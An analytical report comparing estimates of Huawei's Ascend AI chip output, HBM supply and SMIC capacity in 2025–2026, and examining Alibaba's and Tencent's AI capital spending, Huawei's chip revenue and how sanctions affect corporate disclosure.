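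In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire points out that the 950 has lower peak performance than the 910C and suggests that Chinese factories may be struggling to make powerful AI chips at scale. The 950's smaller die does suggest that yield was a problem, because a company with a mediocre yield could sensibly give up some speed per chip to get more computing power from each wafer. But it doesn't show that SMIC can't make the 950 in quantity.

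The comparison assumes the same defect density for both products. SMIC makes the 950 on N+3, its newest process, which probably has more defects than the older N+2. The 950 would lose its advantage in computing power per wafer if N+3 had more than about 0.37 defects per square centimetre while N+2 had 0.2.

Modest changes in the assumed defect density greatly change the estimated yield of large dies. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 percent of 137 mm² phone chips work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, the yield would be 18 percent for the 910C's dies and 35 percent for the 950's. Real yields may be higher than the formula predicts, partly because defects tend to cluster.

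### The competing estimates

The lowest estimate for 2025 came from the American government. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei's production capacity would be "at or below 200,000" Ascend chips, according to the Reuters story *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) gives the figure as "just 200,000", which presents his upper limit as a forecast. Kessler's prepared testimony from July 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*, gives no newer figure for Huawei.

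Other sources were already reporting much higher numbers. According to TrendForce, the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 910B and 910C chips in 2025, which is close to SemiAnalysis's figure.

Some widely quoted totals cover all Chinese chipmakers. *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026*, from the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, forecasts that they will ship 2.123 million accelerators in 2026, up 136 percent, and that Huawei will take more than half the market. ProPakistani's *China Overcomes US Sanctions With Local Chip Shipments to Hit 5 Million* reports that JPMorgan expects shipments to grow from around 1 million chips in 2025 to 5 million in 2028.

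The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, measures Huawei's output in yet another unit, the Nvidia B300. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), Senate testimony by a former US official, cites the Institute's estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. If the Institute compared the chips' peak FP4 performance, where one B300 equals 6.75 Ascend 950s, its range is equivalent to 420,000 to 1.08 million 950s.

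| Source | Date | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, via TrendForce | Spring 2025 | 910B and 910C chips delivered | – | Over 800,000 | – |
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | Ascend production capacity in chips | – | 200,000 or less | – |
| Patel and colleagues (SemiAnalysis) | September 2025 | Ascend chips | 507,000 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, using Chinese HBM |
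| Bloomberg | Late 2025 | 910C chips | – | About 300,000 | About 600,000 |
| Bloomberg | Late 2025 | Ascend dies | – | About 1 million | Up to 1.6 million |
| McGuire, median scenario | December 2025 | Huawei AI chips | – | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high scenario | December 2025 | Huawei AI chips | – | 800,000 | 2 million |
| DIGITIMES | April 2026 | High-end accelerators, all Chinese makers | – | About 900,000 | 2.123 million |
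| Institute for Progress, via Feith | June 2026 | Huawei output in B300-equivalents | – | – | 62,000–160,000 |
| JPMorgan, via ProPakistani | 2026 | AI chips, all Chinese makers | – | About 1 million | – |
| Wall Street Journal, via Epoch AI | 2026 | Ascend chips shipped | – | – | 1.5 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Ascend chips produced | – | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Kessler's 200,000 and SemiAnalysis's 805,000 could both be roughly right if Kessler meant only chips with Chinese-made dies, because Huawei also had a stock of dies from TSMC. SemiAnalysis counts 653,000 910Cs in 2025, each with two dies. If the other chips that year and all those in 2024 were single-die 910Bs, the two years' output contained just under 2 million dies. With a packaging yield of 80 percent, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million. SemiAnalysis puts the TSMC stock at 2.9 million, enough to build all these chips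 without SMIC. Government officials estimate the stock at more than 2 million, in which case Huawei might have needed some dies from SMIC. Either way, Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 is weak evidence of how much Chinese factories could produce.

McGuire probably mixed up the years in his survey of the estimates. He reports that SemiAnalysis expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025 because of the HBM shortage. SemiAnalysis's published estimates were 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. McGuire therefore presents 800,000 as an aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published almost the same figure three months earlier. The correction doesn't change his main conclusion, because even in his high scenario Huawei has only about 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026.

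Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis disagree by a factor of two about how many 910Cs Huawei made in 2025, but they disagree less about its total output. Bloomberg's 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 of the year's roughly 1 million dies. If Huawei put the remaining roughly 400,000 into single-die 910Bs, it made as many as 700,000 chips in total.

DIGITIMES's growth rate implies that about 900,000 Chinese accelerators were made in 2025. If Huawei made 800,000, its competitors together made only 100,000, which seems low. DIGITIMES may have a stricter definition of "high-end" that excludes some 910Bs, or Huawei may have made fewer chips than SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI think.

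Huawei's statements about sales are not enough to establish how many chips it produces. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu said Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Huawei could do that with a small output, because Nvidia can sell so little there. Feith notes that China had not received any of Nvidia's H200s as of April 2026, although Washington had approved their sale.

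### Epoch AI's model for 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's chip output from the supply of memory. It matches each kind of memory available to Huawei with a chip that can use it, then calculates how many chips the supply could support. The conversions to H100-equivalents here use the value per chip given earlier and add up to Epoch AI's total.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
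| 950PR | Not HBM, probably similar to phone memory | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, including stock saved by smuggling | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei therefore makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4 percent as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that figure reaches only 6 percent.

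#### The 750,000 chips without HBM

The largest number in the model is a sales target. Reuters' *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders* (2026) reported in March that large Chinese technology companies planned to order the 950PR after successful tests. In a version of the story from RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, two insiders said Huawei planned to ship around 750,000 of the chips during the year. They expected mass production to start in April and full-scale shipments only in the second half. Epoch AI gives an earlier date for mass production, in the first quarter. On the insiders' schedule, Huawei would have to deliver most of the 750,000 in about six months.

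Weak demand probably did not limit sales. Tom's Hardware reported that even 750,000 chips would probably not meet demand, and Peddie (2026) writes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up.

Epoch AI assumes that none of the 950PRs use HBM, which may also be wrong. Dear Hueman, a small website, cites Reuters as saying that Huawei sells one version of the 950PR with ordinary DDR memory and a more expensive one with HBM. The website is a weak source, and "HBM" may be Huawei's label for its custom memory. Even if the HBM version exists, it can't be a large share of 950PRs without a far larger supply of HBM. Putting 112 GB of HBM in a third of them would take 28 million GB, more than the 23 million GB in all the 950DTs that Epoch AI counts as using Chinese HBM.

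#### The stockpile

For the 910C, Epoch AI starts with SemiAnalysis's estimate that Chinese companies had accumulated 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the American controls took effect. Patel and colleagues attribute 11.4 million of these to Samsung, including 7 million that it shipped in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stockpile, then subtracts what Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025:

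stacks available to Huawei: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million

stacks in finished chips: 300,000 910Bs × 4 + 610,000 910Cs × 8 = 6.08 million

stacks used, including failed packages: 6.08 million ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million

stacks left for 2026: 10.4 million − 7.6 million = 2.8 million

At eight stacks per chip and the same packaging yield, that is enough for 280,000 910Cs. The result depends heavily on Huawei's assumed share of the stockpile. A 70 percent share would be enough for only 150,000 more 910Cs, and a 90 percent share would be enough for 410,000.

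Epoch AI then adds 150,000 910Cs because it thinks smuggled memory was used in place of some of the stockpile in 2025, leaving more for 2026. Its evidence for smuggling is indirect. CoAsia and Faraday, which distribute Samsung products, have allegedly helped HBM reach China. Epoch AI treats any revenue above their normal level as HBM sales, divides it by an assumed price of $15 per GB, and assumes 80 percent of the memory went to Huawei.

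The two companies could have earned the extra revenue in other ways, and the price may be wrong. A Shenzhen broker later quoted $4,000 for a unit of HBM3E, which would be $167 per GB if the unit held 24 GB. The distributors presumably charged much less than the broker, but even at $30 per GB, the same revenue would represent half as much memory. Patel and colleagues had written in September 2025 that both companies' revenue was back to normal, and they believed this trade had stopped. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate speculative and treats it as a scenario.

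#### Chinese HBM

The estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM depends on how quickly CXMT can convert its production lines. Epoch AI again uses figures from SemiAnalysis, which expects CXMT to increase the wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of the resulting memory. It adds the entire output of XMC, a smaller Chinese company, which it estimates at a tenth of CXMT's.

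Two assumptions about timing affect the estimate more than any of these shares, together cutting it to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its rate of 30,000 wafers at the end of the year and that turning a wafer into a finished chip takes five months. Memory for a chip finished in 2026 must therefore come from wafers that CXMT started by about July, when its rate was far below 30,000.

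The estimate also depends on Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei is making the 96 GB version of the 950DT rather than the 144 GB one. Both versions have four HBM stacks, but CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing the eight-die stacks used in the 96 GB version than the twelve-die stacks needed for 144 GB. If every chip were the 144 GB version, the same amount of Chinese memory would be enough for only 160,000 chips.

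Epoch AI's modeled total matches the Wall Street Journal's report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from a Huawei plan and the newspaper's figure is also Huawei's expectation. The HBM figures rely heavily on SemiAnalysis, so Epoch AI's estimate isn't an independent check on that firm's work either.

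### The forecast of a collapse

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to reduce Huawei's output from 805,000 chips that year to 250,000–300,000 in 2026. They thought the stockpile of foreign HBM would run out by the end of 2025 and that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs at eight stacks each. They assumed no smuggling and noted that CXMT could move faster.

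Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is five times the top of that range. Its model shows where the additional 1.2 million chips came from.

| Reason for the difference | Chips |
|---|---|
| 950PRs without HBM | +750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM left over from 2025 | +280,000 |
| Smuggled HBM in 2025 and 2026 | +230,000 |
| Chinese HBM, compared with 300,000 chips in the forecast | −60,000 |
| Net difference | +1,200,000 |

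Huawei's use of other memory explains a little over 60 percent of the gap. Faster growth in CXMT's production explains none of it, because Epoch AI's model includes slightly fewer chips with Chinese HBM than the forecast. The 240,000 950DT chips have four HBM stacks each, or fewer than 1 million stacks in total.

Slower memory is good enough for prefill, so Huawei could use it in the 950PR and save its HBM for the 950DT. Patel and colleagues were too pessimistic when they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use.

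The forecast looks more accurate if it covers only chips with HBM. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei will make 750,000 of these in 2026, 7 percent fewer than SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 for 2025. The memory shortage stopped this part of Huawei's output from growing, but leftover and smuggled memory prevented a collapse.

Computing power also grew more slowly than the number of chips. If a 910B has half the peak performance of a 910C, SemiAnalysis's 2025 total is about 576,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 53 percent higher in computing power but 86 percent higher in chips, because the 950 is weaker than the 910C it replaces.

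Huawei hasn't confirmed any of the 2026 figures, but the forecast would be too low even if the true output were well below 1.5 million. If Huawei made only half the planned 950PRs, its total would still be over 1.1 million. The original forecast could be right only if Huawei made almost none of the planned 950PRs and had far less foreign HBM than Epoch AI thinks.

A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may limit Huawei's production later. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, after which chips with HBM will depend on Chinese production and smuggling. It estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, around 1 percent of Nvidia's output. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which together make a nearly 200-fold gap in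 computing power. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times and the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times. Huawei's weaker chips would then limit the computing power it can produce almost as much as the HBM shortage.

### SMIC's wafers

SMIC seems to have enough capacity to supply Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips. If none of the dies came from TSMC, SMIC would need about 6,100 wafers a month to make those for 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs, assuming 0.2 defects per square centimetre and excluding packaging losses. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below was 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will reach 60,000 in 2026. At twice the defect density, SMIC would need about 19,000 wafers a month, still less than a third of its estimated 2026 capacity.

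SMIC can't give all this capacity to Ascend chips. It also makes Huawei's phone processors, and Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon, which competes with Huawei for both wafers and HBM, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Still, memory limits Huawei more than wafers do unless wafers are far scarcer than these figures suggest.

The capacity figures are harder to check. SMIC reports its total capacity in 8-inch equivalents, counting each 12-inch wafer as 2.25 wafers. The estimated 60,000 advanced wafers a month would therefore appear as 135,000 in a total that also includes much older chips. SMIC's total capital spending also covers factories for both mature and advanced chips, so a large increase shows that the company is expanding, but not how many 7 nm wafers it will make.

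Huawei's own factories make SMIC's accounts even less useful as a guide to total supply. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei uses other companies to control a network of chip factories that could produce more than SMIC. In September 2025, though, SMIC was still making all of Huawei's high-volume chips.

### Tool sales and customs records

Sales of chipmaking machines offer another way to estimate future capacity. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's spending on these machines rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They also report that several important Japanese suppliers earn well over 40 percent of their revenue in China.

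These sales are good evidence of investment, but they don't reliably indicate current output because Chinese companies often buy machines before new controls take effect and install them later. CXMT, for instance, stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be added to the Entity List, though it ultimately wasn't. An analyst who assumed that CXMT was using all those machines in 2025 would have greatly overestimated its production.

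It is also hard to tell from a sale which chips a machine will make. ASML's NXT:1980 lithography machine can print both 7 nm-class and older chips, and Patel and colleagues note that ASML can still sell it to some SMIC sites. Multipatterning makes output even harder to estimate, because the same number of machines can produce very different numbers of chips depending on how many exposures each layer needs.

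China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that makes machines for bonding dies, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies are clearly buying more packaging equipment. But Besi specialises in machines that place individual dies on a wafer, while Huawei's folded phone chips seem to depend on bonding whole wafers together. The main supplier of wafer-bonding equipment, EV Group of Austria, is private and publishes no accounts, so the most relevant sales can't be tracked in this way.

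Customs records include private companies' exports, but they group machines into broad categories. They typically give the value of the goods and the countries involved, but not the factory that will use the machines. An unusually expensive shipment from the Netherlands might be a lithography machine, but the record wouldn't show whether it was going to an advanced production line.

Goods that pass through a third country are a bigger problem. Kessler's 2026 testimony mentions a $252 million settlement with the American company Applied Materials over illegal transshipment of chipmaking equipment. A machine sent to one country and then on to another can appear in the exporter's records under the first destination. Feith adds that American companies also legally supply China from factories outside the United States, so U.S. export statistics miss those machines. Adding up every country's exports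 to China would catch more of these machines, but could count one twice if it crossed two borders.

For memory, the most useful missing number is the share of CXMT's wafers that goes to HBM. SemiAnalysis's estimates imply 8.6 percent in 2026, or 30,000 of about 350,000 wafers a month. If the share were one percentage point higher, CXMT would be starting 12 percent more HBM wafers at the same total capacity. CXMT's total wafer starts therefore aren't enough to determine how many Ascend chips Huawei can make, but the range would narrow considerably if CXMT reported its HBM revenue separately.

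## AI spending and chip revenue

Tencent's capital expenditure for the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), according to Ganglani's *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (2026). That is about as much as Huawei reportedly expects to earn from chips in the whole year. Huawei has other large customers, so Tencent must have spent much of the money on things other than Huawei's chips.

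Capital expenditure includes chips and other long-lived assets. Tencent's figure covers IT infrastructure, data centres, land use rights, offices and intellectual property, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). Tencent reports research spending separately; it was 32.4 billion yuan in the quarter, according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). Adding the two can count the same server twice, because a server bought for training models is first counted as capital expenditure and then as research spending, through depreciation over several years.

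Firms also book equipment and pay for it at different times. 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026) reports that Tencent paid 65.1 billion yuan for capital expenditure in the quarter, less than it booked. But 智东西 calculates that Tencent prepaid 86 billion yuan for computing power, by comparing its free cash flow with and without such prepayments. If both figures are right, at least 21 billion yuan of the prepayments fell outside capital expenditure, perhaps because Tencent will rent that computing power. Tencent's net profit was also 65.1 billion yuan, so someone may have confused the two numbers. Either way, Tencent has paid for a lot of computing power that it hasn't yet received.

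### At home, abroad or rented

How much computing power a company gets for its money depends on which chips it can buy. This table shows what $1 billion would buy if spent entirely on chips, at Epoch AI's assumed prices and at the higher leaked price for the Ascend 950DT.

| Chip and price | Chips | FP4 peak (quintillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (PB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
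| Nvidia B300, $40,000 | 25,000 | 338 | 200 |
| Ascend 950DT, $20,000 | 50,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Ascend 950DT, $37,000 | 27,000 | 54 | 108 |

A Chinese company can't legally import the B300 without a licence that Washington is unlikely to grant, so the first row mostly applies to data centres abroad. The November 2026 rule on remote access restricts those too. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that Chinese companies have less advanced computing power available to rent or build overseas, according to 第一财经.

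Renting chips also affects how much capital expenditure a company reports. Suppose a $40,000 chip rents for $4 an hour, or about $35,000 a year. With $1 billion, a company could buy 25,000 chips and use them for several years, or rent about 28,500 for one year. The purchase would count as capital expenditure, but most of the rent would not. A company that stopped renting Nvidia chips abroad and bought Ascend chips at home could therefore report a large increase in capital expenditure while its computing power fell.

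Prices also change from year to year. Lau called equipment prices in 2026 and 2027 high and expected them to be much lower by 2028. Alibaba partly attributed a 60 percent rise in its third-quarter spending to higher prices for chip components, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). If prices had risen 30 percent, for example, Alibaba would have bought only 23 percent more equipment.

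### The 2026 figures for Alibaba and Tencent

| Company and quarter | Capital expenditure (billion yuan) | Same quarter of 2025 | Growth | Free cash flow (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June | 67.7 | 38.7 | 75% | −44.7 |
| Alibaba, July to September | 50.5 | 31.5 | 60% | −34.5 |
| Tencent, July to September | 81.4 | 13.0 | 527% | −69.1 |

The figures for Alibaba's June quarter come from the company's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). The filing is a safer source than news stories, which sometimes introduce mistakes. For example, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) swaps two digits and gives 67.768 billion yuan instead of 67.678 billion.

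Tencent's growth of 527 percent partly reflects an unusually weak quarter a year earlier. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reports that capital expenditure fell 24 percent to 13 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025. That implies about 17 billion yuan in the same quarter of 2024, so Tencent's latest figure is nearly five times its level of two years earlier. In the first nine months of 2026, Tencent's capital expenditure rose 179 percent to 166.2 billion yuan.

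Alibaba's spending fell by a quarter between June and September. The company says purchasing cycles affect its quarterly figures, so one quarter's spending is a poor guide to its plans.

### Alibaba's 380 billion yuan

In February 2025, Alibaba pledged to spend more than 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Readers can check its progress in its accounts, even without a running total.

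For the financial year that ended in March 2026, Alibaba reported operating cash flow of 76.2 billion yuan and free cash flow of minus 46.6 billion. The difference between the two is mostly capital expenditure, which gives about 122.8 billion yuan for the year. The same calculation for the June 2026 quarter gives 67.6 billion, very close to the reported 67.7 billion. Adding the two latest quarters gives

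122.8 + 67.7 + 50.5 = 241 billion yuan

That is 63 percent of the 380 billion yuan Alibaba pledged, halfway through the three-year period if it began in April 2025. If Alibaba kept spending at the average rate of the last two quarters, it would reach the full amount around the second quarter of 2027, almost a year early. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called the plan "a bit conservative" in November 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies*.

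The total slightly overstates Alibaba's progress toward its pledge because it includes spending unrelated to AI or the cloud. Rising chip prices are a bigger problem because they make a pledge in yuan easier to meet. Alibaba could meet the pledge early and still install less computing power than it had planned.

Alibaba also aims to have data centres with a total capacity of more than 20 gigawatts by 2032. After the November rule, Wu said Alibaba might lower this target and that capital expenditure might fall somewhat, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. He still expects investment to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028. 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026) reports that he doesn't expect positive cash flow until the second half of 2028.

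### When firms blame chip supply

In November 2025, Tencent came closest to blaming a chip shortage for low spending. It told investors its capital expenditure for the year would be below its guidance, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tencent conference call* (2025). Yicai Global reports that chip supply had held back growth in mainland China. But Tencent also said it had enough AI chips in reserve for the time being. Both could be true if Tencent had enough chips for its own products but not to rent to cloud customers.

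A company has an incentive to blame its suppliers, because weak demand would worry investors much more. But Nvidia's accounts support Tencent's explanation. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s between August and October 2025, compared with billions earlier in the year. Chinese companies therefore weren't getting many new chips from Nvidia, although the Chinese government had also discouraged them from buying the H20.

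Alibaba's possible cuts concern future spending. The American rule came out on 16 November 2026, so it can't explain why Alibaba spent less in the September quarter than in the June quarter. Wu expects cloud revenue growth to slow from 53 percent to between 30 and 45 percent next year, citing the rule and uncertain supply. If Alibaba's purchases of domestic chips rise while its overseas construction slows, that would support his explanation.

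Tencent's managers expect the rule to delay model training more than everyday use. Ganglani quotes James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, as saying that the company can serve users with a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips, but Mitchell didn't give the number.

### Companies that disclose less

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine and designs its own AI chips, publishes its total capital expenditure but doesn't separate spending on AI. The state telecom operators break down their budgets in more detail. For 2025, China Mobile planned to spend 37.3 billion yuan of its 151.2 billion yuan budget on computing. That category also includes ordinary cloud servers, so the 37.3 billion yuan is an upper limit on planned AI spending. China Mobile said it would not cap spending to run AI models for customers, so its actual spending could exceed the plan.

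ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is one of the largest buyers of AI chips in China but isn't listed on a stock exchange. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with its plans, that ByteDance would spend about 160 billion yuan in 2026, including 85 billion on AI processors. ByteDance didn't publish this budget, and outsiders have no audited accounts to compare it with. The budget might also leave out the computing power that ByteDance rents abroad.

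### Huawei's accounts

Huawei's audited accounts for 2025 show research spending of 192.3 billion yuan, about 22 percent of revenue. This figure covers everything from phones and cars to telecoms equipment. The interim accounts are less detailed. For the first half of 2025, Huawei reported revenue of 427 billion yuan and research spending of 97 billion. Neither set of accounts lists AI chips separately.

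The widely repeated figures for Huawei's chip revenue, $7.5 billion in 2025 and about $12 billion in 2026, must therefore come from somewhere else. China Money Network published them in July 2026 without naming a source. Its web page's code lists a Fox News article, not a Huawei document, as the original, so the two reports aren't independent. The numbers could have started as a leak, an internal forecast or an analyst's estimate.

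The 2025 and 2026 figures may also not be independent. China Money Network describes a 60 percent increase, which is exactly the difference between $7.5 billion in 2025 and $12 billion in 2026. If someone calculated the 2026 figure by applying a growth rate to the 2025 figure, any error in the first carried over to the second.

Neither figure looks impossible when compared with Huawei's accounts. At 2025 exchange rates, $7.5 billion is about 54 billion yuan, or 14 percent of the 375 billion yuan that Huawei earned from telecoms and computing infrastructure that year. An increase to $12 billion would add about 7 percent to the division's revenue. But a modest change in sales of telecoms equipment could hide an increase of that size in Huawei's 2026 accounts.

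### Why only $8,000 a chip?

Dividing the expected revenue by Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips gives a surprisingly low price:

$12 billion ÷ 1.5 million = $8,000

An Atlas 350, the card with the cheaper 950PR chip, costs about $16,000 by one estimate. At that price, the 750,000 950PRs in Epoch AI's estimate would alone bring in the reported $12 billion in revenue. The 320,000 950DTs would add $6.4 billion at $20,000 each. If the older 910Cs also sold for $16,000, the total would be about $25 billion, roughly twice the reported revenue.

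The problem also appears in the 2025 figures. Revenue of $7.5 billion divided by Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 chips is about $9,400 per chip. An explanation that applies only to the 950 is therefore unlikely to be enough.

| Possible explanation | What would close the gap on its own | How plausible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Too many chips counted | Huawei sells about 750,000 chips, not 1.5 million | Possible, since half of the estimate is a sales plan |
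| Discounts | Customers pay about half the estimated prices | Unlikely for new orders, because supply is short and prices are rising |
| Internal use | Huawei keeps about half of its chips for its own cloud | Probably too many for a cloud business with 32.2 billion yuan in revenue |
| Delayed revenue | Customers receive about half of the chips after December | Likely for some chips, because production was due to increase late in the year |
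| Different product scope | "Chip revenue" covers only about half the price of a card | Possible, since a card also includes a circuit board, memory and cooling |

Several smaller effects could together close most of the gap. Chinese hardware prices usually include 13 percent value-added tax, which a company doesn't count as revenue. Huawei also sells much of its equipment through partners, which keep part of the final customer's payment. Removing the tax reduces the $25 billion to about $22 billion, and a 10 percent margin for partners would leave $20 billion. If a fifth of the chips reached customers in 2027 and Huawei kept 15 percent of the rest, revenue would be about $14 billion. The margin and the shares are illustrative, but none is extreme.

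The low price per chip is therefore consistent with the estimate of 1.5 million chips, but under different assumptions it would be equally consistent with a much smaller number.

Huawei's sales ledger would be conclusive evidence of its chip revenue if it listed the number of chips invoiced, the price before tax and any transfers to Huawei's own cloud business. Huawei's auditors can ask to see such records, but outsiders can't. The next best evidence would be invoices from several large customers, which would establish the real price but not how many chips Huawei sold.

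### Following the money from outside

#### Suppliers' accounts

Money that a cloud company spends on chips should appear as revenue at the companies that sell them. Cambricon's revenue rose from 65 million yuan in the first half of 2024 to 2.88 billion in the first half of 2025, which confirmed that Chinese buyers were spending much more on at least one domestic brand. But Cambricon doesn't name its customers, so outsiders can't use its accounts to confirm what any particular company spent.

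Alibaba's chip design subsidiary, T-Head, may soon provide a better check. It has confidentially applied for a stock-market listing, according to 凤凰网. Alibaba's accounts currently combine T-Head with the cloud business and cancel out sales within the group. If the application goes ahead, a prospectus should show T-Head's revenue and how much of it comes from Alibaba.

#### Nvidia's sales in China

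Nvidia reported revenue of $17.1 billion from China, including Hong Kong, for the financial year that ended in January 2025. This figure roughly indicates the scale of China's legal imports, but it leaves out chips that Chinese companies use outside China. Nvidia assigned revenue to countries by the customer's billing address that year. Singapore accounted for 18 percent of its revenue but less than 2 percent of its shipments, because many customers handled their invoices there. Revenue from smuggled chips can also be recorded under another country.

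#### Public tenders

State-owned companies often have to buy through public tenders, which can reveal quantities and prices. In 2024, China Mobile bought nearly 8,000 AI servers for about 19 billion yuan, mostly from companies that build servers around Huawei's Ascend chips. That is about 2.4 million yuan per server, or 300,000 yuan per chip if each server had eight. This per-chip figure is more than twice the later estimate for an Atlas 350 card, partly because a server also includes processors, memory and network equipment. Analysts who treat the price of a server as the price of its chips would greatly overestimate Huawei's chip revenue.

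Private companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance don't have to publish tenders for their purchases. A tender can also describe chips that the buyer never receives. In 2025, Bloomberg found plans to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centres in western China, even though the United States had banned their export to China. The documents didn't prove that anyone had obtained the chips.

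#### Satellite images

Satellite images can show whether a company has started construction and how quickly it is progressing. The Financial Times used them in 2025 to follow three chip factories linked to Huawei in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. For a data centre, analysts can also count cooling units and backup generators to estimate how much power the building can use. The images can't show whether the server halls are full or which company made the chips.

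#### Power connections

A grid connection limits how many chips a data centre can run, so it would be a natural check on Alibaba's target, which the company states as 20 gigawatts of power. But a connection shows only the maximum supply, and a half-empty building may have the same connection as a full one. Electricity bills would be better evidence of what Alibaba has installed.

Even an accurate power figure leaves computing power uncertain, because some chips use much more power per operation than others. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses about 2.3 times as much power per operation as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, so a gigawatt of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs would provide less than half the peak computing power of a gigawatt of those Nvidia chips. Wu expects Alibaba to keep replacing foreign chips with domestic ones, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic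 Computing Power* (2026). As it does, each gigawatt may provide less computing power than it would have with the latest Nvidia chips.

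## How sanctions change what firms report

Huawei has published the transistor density of its newest phone chip to three digits, but it has not named the factory that makes the chip. Sanctions could explain both choices. Firms may leave out facts that sanctions make dangerous to publish (the concealment argument), and they may advertise their successes because sanctions make visible success more valuable (the display argument).

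### Reasons to conceal

The concealment argument is based on the premise that naming a supplier or a process can bring sanctions on it, and there is good evidence for this. The US added Sophgo to the Entity List about three months after reports connected it to the TSMC die in Huawei's 910B. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using certain Ascend chips could break American export rules, because the chips had probably been made with American technology.

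The obvious objection is that Washington often knows already. SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020, and anyone can read that it makes Huawei's chips. Publishing a fact is costly only if it makes sanctions more likely:

expected cost = increase in the chance of sanctions × loss if they come

Suppose sanctions would cost a supplier 10 billion yuan. If Washington is already watching the supplier, a disclosure might raise the chance of sanctions by only 1 percentage point, for an expected cost of 100 million yuan. If Washington hasn't noticed the supplier, a disclosure might raise the chance by 20 points, for an expected cost of 2 billion yuan. Firms therefore have the most reason to hide suppliers that Washington hasn't noticed. American importers seem to behave similarly. Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's research magazine, describes a study of importers that bought heavily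 from China's cotton and apparel industry. After that trade came under public scrutiny, the importers' names became more likely to disappear from trade records, but the effect was weaker for importers with many visible shipments.

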